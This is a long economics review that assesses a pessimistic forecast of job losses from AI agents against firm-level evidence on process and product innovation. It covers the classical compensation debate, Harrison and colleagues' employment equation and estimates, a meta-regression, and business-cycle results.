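# Forecasting job losses from AI agents with the evidence on process and product innovation

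## Two kinds of innovation and a forecast built on them

Economists who study technology and jobs distinguish two kinds of innovation. Process innovation is a new or improved way of producing or delivering something a firm already sells. Product innovation is a new or significantly improved good or service. A better process lets a firm produce the same goods with fewer hours of work, whereas a new product usually requires workers to make it. Economists have tried for decades to estimate how many jobs each kind adds or removes, and their estimates are an obvious starting point for forecasting how AI agents will affect employment. Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz (2026) review the field in *New Technologies and Employment* and recommend this way of thinking, most of it inherited from nineteenth-century economics, as a benchmark for judging the effect of AI on jobs.

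### Process and product innovation

The usual definitions come from the *Oslo Manual 2018*, a guide for statisticians who survey firms about innovation, published by the OECD and Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. The manual defines a product innovation as a new or improved good or service that differs significantly from what the firm offered before and that the firm has introduced on the market. A business process innovation (the manual's full name for process innovation) is a new or improved process for one or more business functions that differs significantly from the firm's earlier processes and that the firm has brought into use. Besides production, business functions include distribution, marketing and sales, information systems, administration and the development of new products, so a new way of keeping the accounts can qualify.

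In one of the manual's examples, a wholesaler that puts in an online ordering system has a process innovation because it sells the same goods as before but handles the orders differently. In another, a taxi company that starts charging passengers automatically after the ride has a product innovation because the passenger gets a service the company did not offer before.

These definitions compare a firm with its own past (or, if it is newly founded, with what its market and competitors already have), so an established firm that adopts another company's invention unchanged has also innovated. A law office that subscribes to an AI agent built elsewhere therefore counts as a process innovator if the agent significantly changes how the office works. Neither definition depends on jobs or success, so a product that nobody buys still counts. Surveys can therefore record whether a firm innovated in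 its products, its processes or both, but economists have to estimate the effect on employment separately.

### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task of many steps, with little human direction between them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI capabilities and risks, developers build agents by connecting a general-purpose model to tools such as a memory, a web browser and a computer interface. The user then states a goal in ordinary language. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agents in use, lists only systems that can reliably make at least three tool calls on their own, starting from a high-level task and without step-by-step instructions. This excludes a chatbot that answers a question from memory. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026), one of several recent attempts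 to forecast which occupations agents will displace, gives the example of a lawyer who asks an agent to check a lease for unusual indemnity clauses and draft the changes. The agent picks its tools, works through a plan, checks the result and hands over a finished document, which would meet the Index's requirement.

By late 2026, AI agents can do a lot of ordinary office work. OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra model can fill in online forms, update customer records, organise a calendar, research online and test software. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates them by how long a person would need to do the tasks they can finish. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that progress was fast and increasingly hard to measure. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*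 that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

Agents do worse at work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The research group Epoch AI tried agents on its own staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked them by the standards it applies to people. The two leading models scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). A month later, the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra still fell short of the group's standard for an employee, as did four other models (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*,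 2026). For now, then, agents seem more likely to reduce the labour a piece of work requires than to replace whole employees.

### Three questions about jobs

That reduction is easy to confuse with a fall in employment. The question "Will agents cut jobs?" can refer to the labour needed per unit of output, employment at the firm that uses the agent, or employment in the whole economy. Agents can reduce one of these while increasing another.

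Take an invented firm of 100 workers that handles 1,000 insurance claims a week. It adopts an agent, and the labour needed per claim falls by 20%. If the firm still handles 1,000 claims, it now needs 80 workers. Suppose instead that it passes on some of the saving to its customers and its business grows by 30%. Employment is labour per unit times output, so the firm now needs

100 × 0.8 × 1.3 = 104 workers.

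The saving per claim is the same in both cases, but the firm loses 20 jobs in one and gains 4 in the other. Employment would stay level if the number of claims grew by 25%, because 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25.

Neither figure shows how total employment in the economy changes. If the 300 extra claims are new to the industry, the firm's 4 new jobs are a net gain. If they all came from rivals that still need one worker for every ten claims, those rivals need 30 fewer people, and the industry has a net loss of 26 jobs. A full count would also include the people who build and maintain the agent, and any jobs created where customers spend the money they save. Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz warn that effects measured in firm data may change, or even reverse, at the level of an industry or the whole economy.

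### The forecast as an argument

The pessimistic forecast about agents draws on this literature, and its reasoning has four steps:

1. Process innovation cuts jobs, and product innovation creates them.
2. AI agents are mainly process innovation.
3. Compensation for the lost jobs, through lower prices, new investment and other market responses, will be partial or slow.
4. Therefore AI agents will reduce employment.

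IZA's *Innovation and employment in the era of artificial intelligence*, a short review from a labour-economics institute in Bonn, already makes a similar forecast, with significant job losses in the industries that adopt AI and robots and weaker job creation in the industries that supply them. The forecast is based on a statistical study of research spending and capital investment in 19 European countries between 1998 and 2016. That study did not examine AI, but the review applies its results to AI.

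The argument looks valid, but two of its premises are ambiguous. On one reading, premise 1 is close to a definition. If a process innovation means making the same output with less labour, it cuts jobs when output is fixed. Nobody disputes this, but it is little help in forecasting because output seldom stays fixed. The forecast needs the empirical claim that firms which introduce new processes end up with fewer workers even after their prices and sales have adjusted. But an estimate of that effect already includes some of the compensation in premise 3, since lower prices bring the innovating firm extra sales. A forecaster who adds the gains from lower prices to such an estimate counts the effect of those sales twice.

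Premise 3 is true if compensation is either partial or complete but slow. If it is partial, employment stays below the level it would otherwise have reached. If it is complete but slow, employment dips and recovers, so the conclusion in step 4 is true for some years and false afterwards. A forecast without a date does not distinguish between these two cases.

Optimists accept premise 1 but reject premises 2 and 3. They argue that agents are products as well as processes, because some firms sell them, others use them to offer services that were previously too expensive, and cheaper development lets more people start businesses. If new products create jobs, premise 1 then supports the optimists' case. *AI and the Economy* (2026) makes a similar argument from precedent, noting that computers reduced the demand for many clerical occupations while creating entire industries. The paper considers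 it plausible, perhaps even likely, that AI will create more jobs than it destroys, but leaves open the size and timing of the effect.

*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) has the best numbers for the optimist. It uses US census records from 1982 to 1998, when computers were spreading through the economy. Over that period, newly founded firms added an average of 2.78 million payroll jobs a year, while existing firms shed just under a million on net. By 1998, firms that had entered since 1978 supplied 42% of payroll employment. The paper also cites an estimate that roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940.

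These figures show where the new jobs appeared, but not what caused them. A new firm starts from zero workers, so it always counts as a pure gain in such accounts, with or without computers. Esposito and Zhang, who both work at the AI company micro1, themselves argue that losses in existing work tend to come before the gains, which supports the "slow" half of premise 3.

The next three sections examine the evidence for premise 1, that process innovation cuts jobs and product innovation creates them. They cover how economists measure the two effects, how well the pattern holds in later studies, and why gains at one firm can be losses for its industry. Two sections on premise 2 then cover which kind of innovation an agent is and what has happened to employment where AI is made and used. For premise 3, one section covers the mechanisms that can replace lost jobs, and another covers why losses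 can appear before gains. The last two sections deal with step 4, first turning the estimates into a forecast and then judging what the evidence supports.

### The classical dispute over compensation

Premise 3 is by far the oldest part of the debate. The French economist Jean-Baptiste Say, in *A Treatise on Political Economy*, first published in 1803, conceded that a new machine throws some people out of work but thought the harm would pass, because machines come into use slowly, building them takes labour, and the cheaper product benefits everyone, including the displaced workers. He argued that low prices eventually increase consumption so much that the trade employs more workers than before. His main example was printing. He reckoned that one printer did the work of 200 copyists and so put 199 of them out of work, yet before long there were more printers than there had ever been copyists.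 The English economist David Ricardo at first reached the same conclusion by a different route. He reasoned that if machinery quadrupled the output of stockings while demand only doubled, some stocking-makers would lose their jobs, but the capital that had paid their wages would still exist, and its owner would want to employ just as much labour in making something else. In 1819 he told Parliament that machinery did not lessen the demand for labour, as Piero Sraffa notes in his *Editor's Intro to Principles of Political Economy*.

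Two years later Ricardo took it back. In "On Machinery", a chapter added to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, he imagined a capitalist who spends £13,000 a year on wages and sets half his men to building a machine for a year. His profit stays at £2,000, but the food and necessaries his men produce fall in value from £15,000 to £7,500, and once he has taken his profit only £5,500 remains for the next year's wages. The owner is no poorer, but the money available for wages has fallen by more than half. Ricardo concluded that the workers' belief that machinery often harms them was "not founded on prejudice and error", although he still expected inventions to come gradually and new savings to restore the demand for labour in time. Karl Marx, in *Capital* (1867), named the optimists' doctrine the "theory of compensation" and attacked it with the example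 of a carpet factory. The owner dismisses 50 of his 100 workmen, who earn £30 a year each, and spends the £1,500 saved on machinery. That frees no capital to hire them elsewhere, because the money is now in the machine. Had the machine cost only £1,000, the remaining £500 would have employed at most 16 of the 50. Marx accepted that machinery could raise employment in other industries and create new ones, but he thought the new industries employed few people. The 1861 census for England and Wales recorded 94,145 people in gas, telegraphs, photography, steam navigation and railways, out of some eight million at work.

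## How the employment effects of each kind are measured

Ricardo, Say and Marx argued mainly from invented examples and rough estimates. Economists now have surveys in which thousands of firms report what they introduced, what they sold and how many people they employed. *Does innovation stimulate employment?* (Harrison, Jaumandreu and colleagues, 2014) uses one such survey to estimate the effects of process and product innovation separately. The data cover about 20,000 firms in France, Germany, Spain and the UK between 1998 and 2000, and other economists have since applied the model to other countries, including Italy and China. The paper's estimates are a good test of premise 1, that process innovation cuts jobs and product innovation creates them.

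### Why a simple comparison fails

The obvious way to measure the effect of innovation on employment is to compare firms that innovated with firms that did not. In German manufacturing, employment grew by 6.0% over the two years at process-only innovators (firms with a new process but no new product) and by 2.4% at firms with no innovation. Employment also grew faster at process-only innovators in French, Spanish and British manufacturing. But the German process-only innovators increased their sales by 21.7%, twice as much as the non-innovators. The comparison therefore combines a fall in the labour needed per unit with a rise in the number of units. It cannot show how large either change is, so it does not establish that new processes create jobs.

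The same mixture helps to explain why earlier studies disagreed. Economists who related employment to a yes-or-no measure of process innovation found effects ranging from negative to positive. Harrison and colleagues argue that such estimates combine displacement and extra demand in proportions that differ from sample to sample. Controlling for a firm's total sales growth does not solve the problem. When Harrison and colleagues did this in the *Online Appendix* to their paper, the estimated effect of process-only innovation was indistinguishable from zero in seven of eight samples and positive in the eighth, Spanish manufacturing.

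### The survey question behind the model

They could do better because of a single question in the Community Innovation Survey, which national statistical offices across the European Union carry out to a common design. Firms reported their turnover and number of employees in 1998 and 2000, and whether they had introduced new or significantly improved products or processes in that period. *The Third Community Innovation Survey*, Eurostat's questionnaire for this round, also required firms with new products to estimate what percentage of their turnover in 2000 came from those products.

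Economists can use that percentage to split a firm's growth into the part from old products and the part from new ones. Suppose a firm sold goods worth €100 million in 1998 and €120 million in 2000, and reports that 30% of the second figure came from new products. It sold €36 million of new products and €84 million of old ones, so its sales of old products fell by 16%, while new products added 36% of its original turnover. Eurostat's question library, *Turnover from product innovations* (2022), shows that Eurostat has kept the question in every round up to the 2022 survey, so economists can re-estimate the model on recent data.

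The definitions matter when applying the results to AI agents. A product only had to be new to the firm, as in the *Oslo Manual 2018*. A process innovation meant new production technology or a new method of supplying services or delivering products, and Eurostat told firms to leave out purely organisational or managerial changes. The manual's definition is broader because it also covers administration. A firm that changed only how it kept its accounts might not have counted as a process innovator in 2000.

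### Building the equation

Start with a firm that makes only old products. The labour it needs equals its output divided by its efficiency, meaning output per worker. For small changes, then:

employment growth = growth of old-product output − growth of efficiency

When the firm launches a new product, the number of workers needed to make it depends on how much the firm makes and how efficiently. θ1 is the firm's efficiency in making old products at the start of the period, and θ2 is its efficiency in making the new one. The workers on the new product, as a share of the original workforce, are (θ1 ÷ θ2) × (new output ÷ original output). The ratio θ1 ÷ θ2 is the relative efficiency, β. If β is 1, the new product needs as much labour as an old one for the same output, and if β is 0.8, it needs 20% less.

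The last step is to divide efficiency growth into a part that all firms share and an extra part at firms with a new process. With old-product growth moved to the left-hand side, and sales standing in for output, the equation becomes

l − g1 = α0 + α1·d + β·g2 + ε

where

- l is the growth of the firm's employment between 1998 and 2000, in per cent;
- g1 is the growth of its sales of old products, after subtracting the price inflation of its industry;
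- α0 is the productivity trend with a minus sign, so a value of −7 means that an average firm with no new process needs about 7% less labour for the same old-product output two years later;
- d equals 1 for a process-only innovator and 0 for every other firm;
- α1 is the further change in labour at process-only innovators, again for a given output of old products;
- g2 is sales of new products in 2000 as a percentage of the firm's total sales in 1998;
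- β is the relative efficiency just defined;
- ε is the error, which absorbs everything else that affected the firm, such as an unexpected breakdown.

For the firm with €120 million of sales, d is 0 because it has a new product. If the productivity trend is −5 and β is 1, the firm's employment grows by −5 − 16 + 36 = 15%.

The equation assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that a firm that doubles all its inputs doubles its output. At a given efficiency, labour therefore changes in proportion to production, which is why g1 appears on the left without a coefficient. The equation also assumes that the price of labour relative to other inputs stays the same. If machines or software become cheaper and firms replace workers with them, the equation counts the saving in labour as technical progress. In *Employment Effects of Different Innovation Activities*, which studies the same German firms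 and credits the original model to Jaumandreu, Peters (2004) could check this second assumption for about half of the manufacturers. Adding the growth of labour costs changed the process coefficient only from −5.9 to −6.2.

The position of g1 also determines what α1 measures. A firm's sales of old products may change because the whole market is growing, because the firm cuts its prices after improving its process, or because new products (its own or a rival's) draw customers away. g1 includes all three effects. So α1 estimates the displacement effect, the fall in labour for a given output, and leaves out most of the compensation from lower prices. A negative α1 supports premise 1 only on the reading that makes the premise nearly true by definition. To learn whether firms with new processes end up with fewer workers, one has to add the change in their sales.

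### Why new-product sales need an instrument

Harrison and colleagues observed the value of new-product sales, but the labour a firm needs depends on the quantity it makes. If a new product sells for 20% more than the old one, its sales overstate how much of it the firm made. Such price differences add noise to g2, and noise in an explanatory variable biases its estimated coefficient towards zero. An ordinary regression would therefore underestimate β and make new products look more labour-saving than they are.

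The standard remedy is an instrumental variable, which is correlated with the real growth of new products but not with the noise. The estimate then uses only the variation in g2 that the instrument predicts. Here the instrument is how far each firm said innovation had widened its range of goods or services, on a four-point scale from "not relevant" to "high". A wider range should go with more new-product sales but does not imply higher or lower prices. The survey also included ratings for better quality and larger market share, but better quality probably goes with higher prices and a larger share with lower ones.

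The correction raised the estimates of β. In manufacturing, the ordinary estimates ranged from 0.77 in France to 0.87 in Germany, and the instrumented ones from 0.98 to 1.02. The authors added two more instruments, whether the firm drew ideas from its customers and whether it did research continuously, and a standard test found no conflict between the three. The same test rejected a set of instruments deliberately chosen to be doubtful in five of the eight samples, so it has some power to detect bad ones.

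Some doubt remains about the main instrument. The paper treats the rating as a description of what the firm was aiming for, but Eurostat asked about the effect innovation had had by the end of 2000. A firm whose new line had sold better than expected may well have given a higher rating, and the instrument would then pick up some of the shocks it is meant to avoid. An instrument that predates the sales in question, the firm's earlier research spending, was available only for German manufacturing, and adding it gave a β of 1.02.

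### The estimates

These are the instrumented results of Harrison and colleagues, with standard errors in brackets. A standard error indicates how far an estimate may be off because of chance in sampling. The true value usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate.

| Sample | Productivity trend (α0) | Process-only innovation (α1) | Relative efficiency (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing, France | −3.5 (0.8) | −1.3 (1.6) | 0.98 (0.06) |
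| Manufacturing, Germany | −7.0 (1.4) | −6.2 (2.9) | 1.01 (0.07) |
| Manufacturing, Spain | −6.1 (0.9) | +2.5 (1.8) | 1.02 (0.04) |
| Manufacturing, UK | −6.3 (0.9) | −3.5 (1.9) | 0.99 (0.05) |
| Services, France | −5.3 (2.5) | −1.5 (3.5) | 1.16 (0.13) |
| Services, Germany | −3.4 (3.1) | +1.5 (3.1) | 0.92 (0.08) |
| Services, Spain | −4.0 (2.3) | −0.4 (3.4) | 0.99 (0.08) |
| Services, UK | −5.5 (1.6) | +3.2 (3.5) | 1.05 (0.06) |

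The estimates of β are the firmest result. All eight are close to 1, and even the highest, for French services, is only a little more than one standard error from 1. A euro of new-product sales therefore supported about as much employment as a euro of old-product sales. This is a more modest finding than "product innovation creates jobs", because new products add jobs at a firm only if its total sales grow, not if they replace old products euro for euro.

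The process coefficients are much less certain. In German manufacturing, process-only innovators needed 6.2% less labour than non-innovators for the same old-product sales, on top of the 7% saving that firms achieved anyway, but the plausible range for the 6.2% figure runs from about 0.5% to 12%. The British estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the French and Spanish estimates could easily be due to chance.

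None of the four estimates for services is significant either, but they are too imprecise to show that the effects are zero. With standard errors above 3, the French estimate is compatible with a displacement of 8% and the British one with an increase of 10%. The price data were also cruder, with a single index for the whole French service sector. Peters adds that firms often tailor services to individual customers and have no clearly structured production process, which makes it hard to separate an old service from a new one. A forecaster would most want a precise estimate for services, since agents do mostly office work.

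The yes-or-no measure also lumps together process changes made to save labour, improve quality or comply with new rules. Peters separated the German process-only innovators that had cut costs from the rest. In manufacturing, the coefficient was −8.1 for the cost-cutters, which is significant, and −3.2 for the others, which is not. *Innovation output and barriers to innovation* (Larsson, 2004) found that, across 12 European Union countries, only 20% of innovating industrial firms and 11% of those in services thought innovation had done much to reduce their labour costs per unit. If firms adopt agents chiefly to save labour, the coefficient for cost-cutters is probably the closer match. For product innovation, by contrast, Peters found similar values of β for products new to the market and for imitations of what competitors already sold.

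### What missing prices do to the displacement effect

Harrison and colleagues had price indices for industries but not for individual firms, and they acknowledge that this leads them to understate displacement.

Suppose a new process raises a firm's efficiency by 10%. The firm cuts its price by 6% while its competitors leave theirs unchanged, and customers buy 9% more. Employment changes by 9 − 10 = −1%. An economist with data on the firm's output would compare this with the 9% rise in output and correctly find a displacement effect of 10%. But the value of the firm's sales rises by only 9 − 6 = 3%, and adjusting it with an industry price index makes little difference because the index barely reflects one firm's price cut. An economist using these sales data would compare −1% with +3% and find a displacement effect of only 4%.

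If firms pass a share τ of their cost savings on to customers (the pass-through, here 0.6), the regression recovers only (1 − τ) × α1. At a pass-through of 100%, the estimated displacement would be zero however much labour the new process saved. The industry indices partly correct for this, to the extent that firms in an industry change their prices together. The German figure of −6.2 is therefore best treated as a lower bound on the labour saved, subject to sampling error, and French firms may have saved labour even though the estimate for them is insignificant.

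The authors suggest that high pass-through also explains the Spanish result, but on their own formula, a pass-through between 0 and 100% can only shrink a negative coefficient towards zero, not make it positive. In a draft of the paper under the same title, Harrison, Jaumandreu and colleagues (2004) suggested that some firms might introduce new processes because their productivity has been falling, but admitted that it was not obvious why this should be more common in Spain. Chance is a simpler explanation, since the Spanish estimate is only 1.4 standard errors from zero.

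### Where employment growth came from

The coefficients describe individual firms. To see how much each kind of innovation contributed to average employment growth, Harrison and colleagues multiplied each effect by the share of firms it applies to. For German manufacturing over the two years, the result is

−7.5 − 0.6 + 6.0 + 8.0 = 5.9% employment growth.

The productivity trend, weighted by industry, reduced labour requirements by 7.5%, and new processes at process-only innovators reduced them by another 0.6%. Higher sales of old products at firms that launched no new products added 6.0%. Product innovators added a net 8.0% through their sales, as new products contributed 16.9 points and falling sales of old products at the same firms subtracted 8.9.

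| Manufacturing | Productivity trend | Process-only innovation | Old products, at firms without new ones | New products, net | Employment growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | −1.9 | −0.1 | +4.8 | +5.5 | 8.3 |
| Germany | −7.5 | −0.6 | +6.0 | +8.0 | 5.9 |
| Spain | −5.7 | +0.3 | +12.2 | +7.4 | 14.2 |
| UK | −6.8 | −0.4 | +9.0 | +4.8 | 6.6 |

The process column looks negligible beside the others, and in services it is smaller still, between −0.1 and +0.2. This is mostly because it covers so few firms. Only 10.2% of the German manufacturers were process-only innovators, and 10.2% of −6.2 is −0.6. Larsson reports a similar pattern across the European Union, where 8% of industrial firms and 5% of service firms had introduced only a new process, while 25% and 20%, respectively, had introduced both a process and a product.

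Most firms with new processes also launched a product, so they have d = 0 in the equation. The authors assume that those processes served the new products, in which case any labour they saved would lower β. In the *Online Appendix* they try the opposite assumption, that the processes served the old products, and find no significant labour saving in any of the four countries. In French and British manufacturing the effect is positive, though only marginally significant. These results give some support to the authors' original assumption, but the survey did not include a question about which products a new process was for.

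The trend column probably also contains a good deal of process innovation. Harrison and colleagues attribute the trend to learning, the spread of innovations from earlier years and general-purpose technologies, which have uses across the whole economy. In Germany the trend was twelve times as large as the process term. If a firm's staff gradually learned to hand more of their work to agents but the firm never reported a new process, the effect on jobs would appear in the trend. Using −0.6 as the typical job loss from labour-saving technology would therefore leave out most of the loss.

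### Whether process innovators ended up with fewer workers

When sales are included, manufacturers that made only process innovations took on more people than non-innovators did. This is because their extra sales of old products were on average 1.4 to 1.5 times the labour saved. Those sales grew faster than at non-innovators by 1.8 percentage points in France, 9.6 in Germany and 4.9 in the UK, while the displacement effects from saving labour were 1.3, 6.2 and 3.5 points.

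Harrison and colleagues interpret that ratio as a price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by 1%. If firms passed the full saving on to customers, and lower prices account for all of the extra sales, each 1% price cut raised the quantity sold by 1.4% to 1.5%. An elasticity above 1 means the extra demand outweighs the displacement. They conclude that process innovation, as a whole, did not reduce employment.

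That is evidence against the stronger reading of premise 1, but the estimate of the elasticity is unreliable. Firms may install a new process because orders are already growing, in which case the process did not cause that growth. Larsson found that 29% of innovating industrial firms reported a large gain in production capacity, a larger share than reported a large cut in unit labour costs. The lack of firm-level prices also distorts the ratio. In the example above, dividing the observed 3% growth in sales by the observed 4% displacement gives 0.75, half the true elasticity of 9 ÷ 6 = 1.5. When a price cut wins customers from competitors, the firm's elasticity will also be higher than the whole market's.

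The pattern does not carry over to services. In France, Germany and Spain, sales of old products grew no faster at service firms with only a new process than at those with no innovation. Only the UK had a gap like those in manufacturing. Employment grew by 9.9% at French service firms with only a new process, compared with 14.2% at those with no innovation. These are simple averages for a few hundred firms at most, and many other factors may explain the differences. Still, the evidence that extra demand makes up for labour-saving processes comes from manufacturing.

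### How much growth came from competitors

Some of the jobs at product innovators must have come at the expense of other firms. Harrison and colleagues try to put bounds on this business stealing. They divide the net sales growth of product innovators into three parts: the growth they would have had anyway, the market expansion caused by the new products, and sales taken from firms without new products. They cannot observe any of the three directly, so they assume that sales of old products would have grown at the same rate in all firms if the new ones had not existed.

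They then consider two cases. The first assumes that new products did not expand the market. Business stealing then accounts for 2 to 3 percentage points of employment growth at product innovators in manufacturing, and 5 to 7 points in services. That is at most about a third of the net jobs these firms created. The second assumes that market expansion equalled 30% of the growth that old products would have had. Stealing then falls almost to zero in manufacturing, and expansion accounts for roughly 30% to 40% of the net jobs. In German manufacturing, product innovators had net sales growth of 16.5%, of which stealing accounts for 2.3 points in the first case and 0.6 in the second.

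The upper bound is useful because it rests on the least favourable assumption about market expansion. The authors chose the 30% in the other case as an illustration because they had no reliable estimate. Both cases also assume equal growth. The authors concede that firms with declining products may be the most likely to launch new ones. If so, those firms would have grown more slowly without the new products, and more of their actual growth could have come from competitors. The calculation also covers only product innovators, so it does not show how many customers process-only innovators won from their rivals by charging less. Economists have since examined that question for firms that adopt robots.

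### The firms and years behind the estimates

All four economies were growing strongly between 1998 and 2000. The authors accept that this influenced the size of the effects and ask how far so much job creation was peculiar to the period. The growth of old-product sales, which did most to offset displacement in Spain and the UK, would presumably disappear first in a recession. They cite a later study by Peters of the German downturn of 2000–2002, which found smaller effects but a similar pattern, with new products still responsible for much of the employment growth.

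Two years is also a short time in which to judge an innovation. As a check, Harrison and colleagues compare their results with two earlier studies that followed British and German firms for much longer. Those studies imply that an innovation eventually raises a firm's employment by about 5%. The corresponding gap between innovators and non-innovators in Harrison and colleagues' data is 4.8%, so a longer period might not have changed the results much.

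The sample leaves out firms that started, closed or merged between 1998 and 2000. The estimates therefore omit jobs lost when a firm shut down because a competitor's new process had undercut it, as well as jobs created at start-ups founded to sell something new. The data also lacked any breakdown of each firm's workforce, so a firm that replaced ten clerks with ten engineers would show no change in employment.

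Finally, most of the innovations were small. A product counted as an innovation if the firm itself thought it significantly improved, and Harrison and colleagues say their data are unlikely to include many "drastic" innovations, which change the structure of a whole market. A forecaster who expects agents to bring drastic innovations would be applying the estimates well outside the range of cases they come from.

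## How well the pattern holds in later studies

Harrison and colleagues studied four countries during two years of strong growth. Economists have since fitted the same equation to surveys from other parts of Europe, Latin America, Africa and Asia, some of which cover the financial crisis. *The effects of product and process innovation on employment* (Arenas Díaz, Guerrero and Heijs, 2024) collects 27 of these papers, which contain 313 pairs of estimates, each with one for new products (β) and one for process-only innovation (α1). It compares them in a meta-regression, a statistical analysis in which each data point is an estimate from an earlier study.

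The 313 pairs are not independent tests. The average paper supplies more than eleven of them, and four of the 27 papers, including the one by Harrison and colleagues, use the 1998–2000 surveys from the same few countries.

### New products

The average β is 0.95, so a euro of new-product sales supports about 95% as much labour as a euro of old-product sales. Arenas Díaz and colleagues then corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer statistically significant results. An imprecise study reaches significance only if its estimate is large. If the published estimates rise with their standard errors, some of the small ones may therefore have gone unpublished. The correction fits the line

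estimate = b0 + b1 × standard error

and takes b0, the value expected from a perfectly precise study, as the true effect. This gives a β of 0.86, and a variant that uses the squared standard error gives 0.88.

The correction probably goes too far. About a third of the estimates come from ordinary regressions, which understate β and have smaller standard errors than instrumented regressions. Dachs, Hud and colleagues (2017), in *Employment Effects of Innovations over the Business Cycle*, estimated the model both ways for manufacturers in 26 European countries. Using instruments raised β from about 0.9 to almost exactly 1 and roughly doubled the standard errors. A pool of both types will therefore show higher estimates alongside larger standard errors even if journals publish everything.

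The difference matters little in practice. If new products add 20% to a firm's sales, they add about 17% to its labour needs when β is 0.86 and 20% when β is 1.

### Process-only innovation

The process coefficient is much less consistent. On average, process-only innovators needed 0.86% less labour than non-innovators for the same output of old products, but the estimates range from −12.5 to +26.3. Judging by the reported standard errors, chance alone would produce roughly half of the variance. These are the simple averages that Arenas Díaz and colleagues report:

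| Sample | Pairs of estimates | New products (β) | Process-only innovation (α1) | Range of α1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 313 | 0.95 | −0.86 | −12.5 to +26.3 |
| Manufacturing | 254 | 0.96 | −1.09 | −12.5 to +26.3 |
| Services | 46 | 0.89 | −0.03 | −5.0 to +8.0 |
| Developed countries | 145 | 0.92 | −1.94 | −12.5 to +8.0 |
| Developing countries | 168 | 0.97 | +0.06 | −5.8 to +26.3 |

Some of the paper's other figures contain errors. It lists a standard error of −1.30, but standard errors can't be negative. Its breakdown by method lists 112 instrumented estimates and 201 ordinary ones, but its summary gives the instrumented share as 64%, which is 201 out of 313. The two labels appear to be swapped. If so, the instrumented estimates average 1.01 for new products and −0.29 for process-only innovation, and the ordinary estimates average 0.83 and −1.87 respectively.

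The swapped reading also makes more sense statistically. If a regression underestimates β, its baseline must be higher to fit the employment of product innovators, and process-only innovators then look worse against that baseline. The same happens in the data of Dachs and colleagues, where using instruments shrinks the process coefficient in every phase of the business cycle. Estimates that use instruments, the better method, therefore show even less displacement than the overall average suggests.

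After correction for publication bias, the process estimate is −0.05 or −0.07, depending on the variant, and neither is statistically significant. These estimates are not reliable enough to use in a forecast. One corrected estimate for developed countries has a standard error of 0.008, whereas Dachs and colleagues could not get below 0.8 with more than 67,000 observations. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so making one a hundred times smaller would take about 10,000 times as much data.

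A more likely explanation is that some papers record 2% growth as 0.02 and others as 2. The correction gives more weight to estimates with small standard errors, so papers that use fractions would dominate it, and −0.05 could mean anything from 0.05% to 5%. This may also be why the meta-regression shows more displacement in developing countries even though the simple averages show the opposite. Mixed units would also pull the simple averages towards zero, but by less.

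### Booms and recessions

Harrison and colleagues could not tell how far their results depended on a growing economy. Dachs and colleagues used about 200,000 observations from 1998 to 2010 and grouped them by the state of each country's economy. Growth is positive and rising in an upturn, peaks in a boom, is falling but still positive in a downturn, and is negative in a recession. The table shows their instrumented estimates, with standard errors in brackets. The last column shows how much product innovators' sales of new and old products combined contributed to average employment growth across all firms.

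| Phase | Process-only innovation | Organisational innovation | Relative efficiency (β) | Product innovation, net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upturn | −1.7 (0.8) | −2.3 (0.5) | 0.99 | +2.7 |
| Boom | −0.2 (1.4) | +0.5 (0.7) | 0.97 | +5.3 |
| Downturn | −1.8 (0.9) | −1.4 (0.6) | 1.00 | +2.6 |
| Recession | −0.2 (1.0) | −0.7 (0.5) | 0.99 | −2.4 |

β hardly moves, but the number of jobs that come with new products depends heavily on demand. In recessions, new products still added 8.5 points to employment growth, but falling sales of old products at the same firms took away 10.9. New products did soften the blow, as employment fell by 2.3% at product innovators and by 5.6% at firms with no innovation. Peters, Dachs and colleagues (2022), in *Employment and innovation in recessions*, extended the data to 2014 and found this resilience only at small and medium-sized firms.

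The business cycle is a less convincing explanation for the process results. Dachs and colleagues expected the most displacement in downturns and recessions, when firms are under pressure to cut costs, but found almost none in recessions. The differences between the phases are also small relative to their standard errors.

The column on organisational innovation may be more relevant to AI agents, because a company that reorganises its accounts department around an agent might well report an organisational innovation. This category covers changes that the 2000 survey did not count as process innovation, including new business practices, new ways of organising work (such as removing a layer of management) and new relations with outside partners. In upturns, these changes reduced the labour needed for a given output by 2.3%, more than new processes did, and the estimate is more precise. However,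 these figures are for manufacturers.

### Employment after sales have adjusted

All these process estimates hold output fixed, so they test only the weak reading of premise 1. In *Effects of innovation on employment*, Lachenmaier and Rottmann (2011) let sales vary. They used annual surveys of 1,073 German manufacturers between 1982 and 2002 to relate each firm's employment to its employment in the previous two years and its recent innovations. Because growing firms may innovate more, they used earlier values of these variables as instruments.

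Process innovation raised employment more than product innovation did. In the version that leaves out innovations from the current year, a new process raised employment by 2.4% after one year. It added a further 1.6% the following year, and part of the first gain persisted, so employment was about 3.4% higher after two years, before the effect started to fade. Product innovation had a weakly significant effect of about 1.4%, and only after two years.

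Harrison and colleagues' largest displacement estimate, −6.2, also came from German manufacturing. The two results are compatible, since only the newer one includes the effect of extra sales. But Lachenmaier and Rottmann kept only firms that had answered for at least six years in a row, which leaves out many that closed. Their process innovators also include firms that launched new products in the same year. The regression controls for product innovation, but it may not fully separate the two effects when they occur together.

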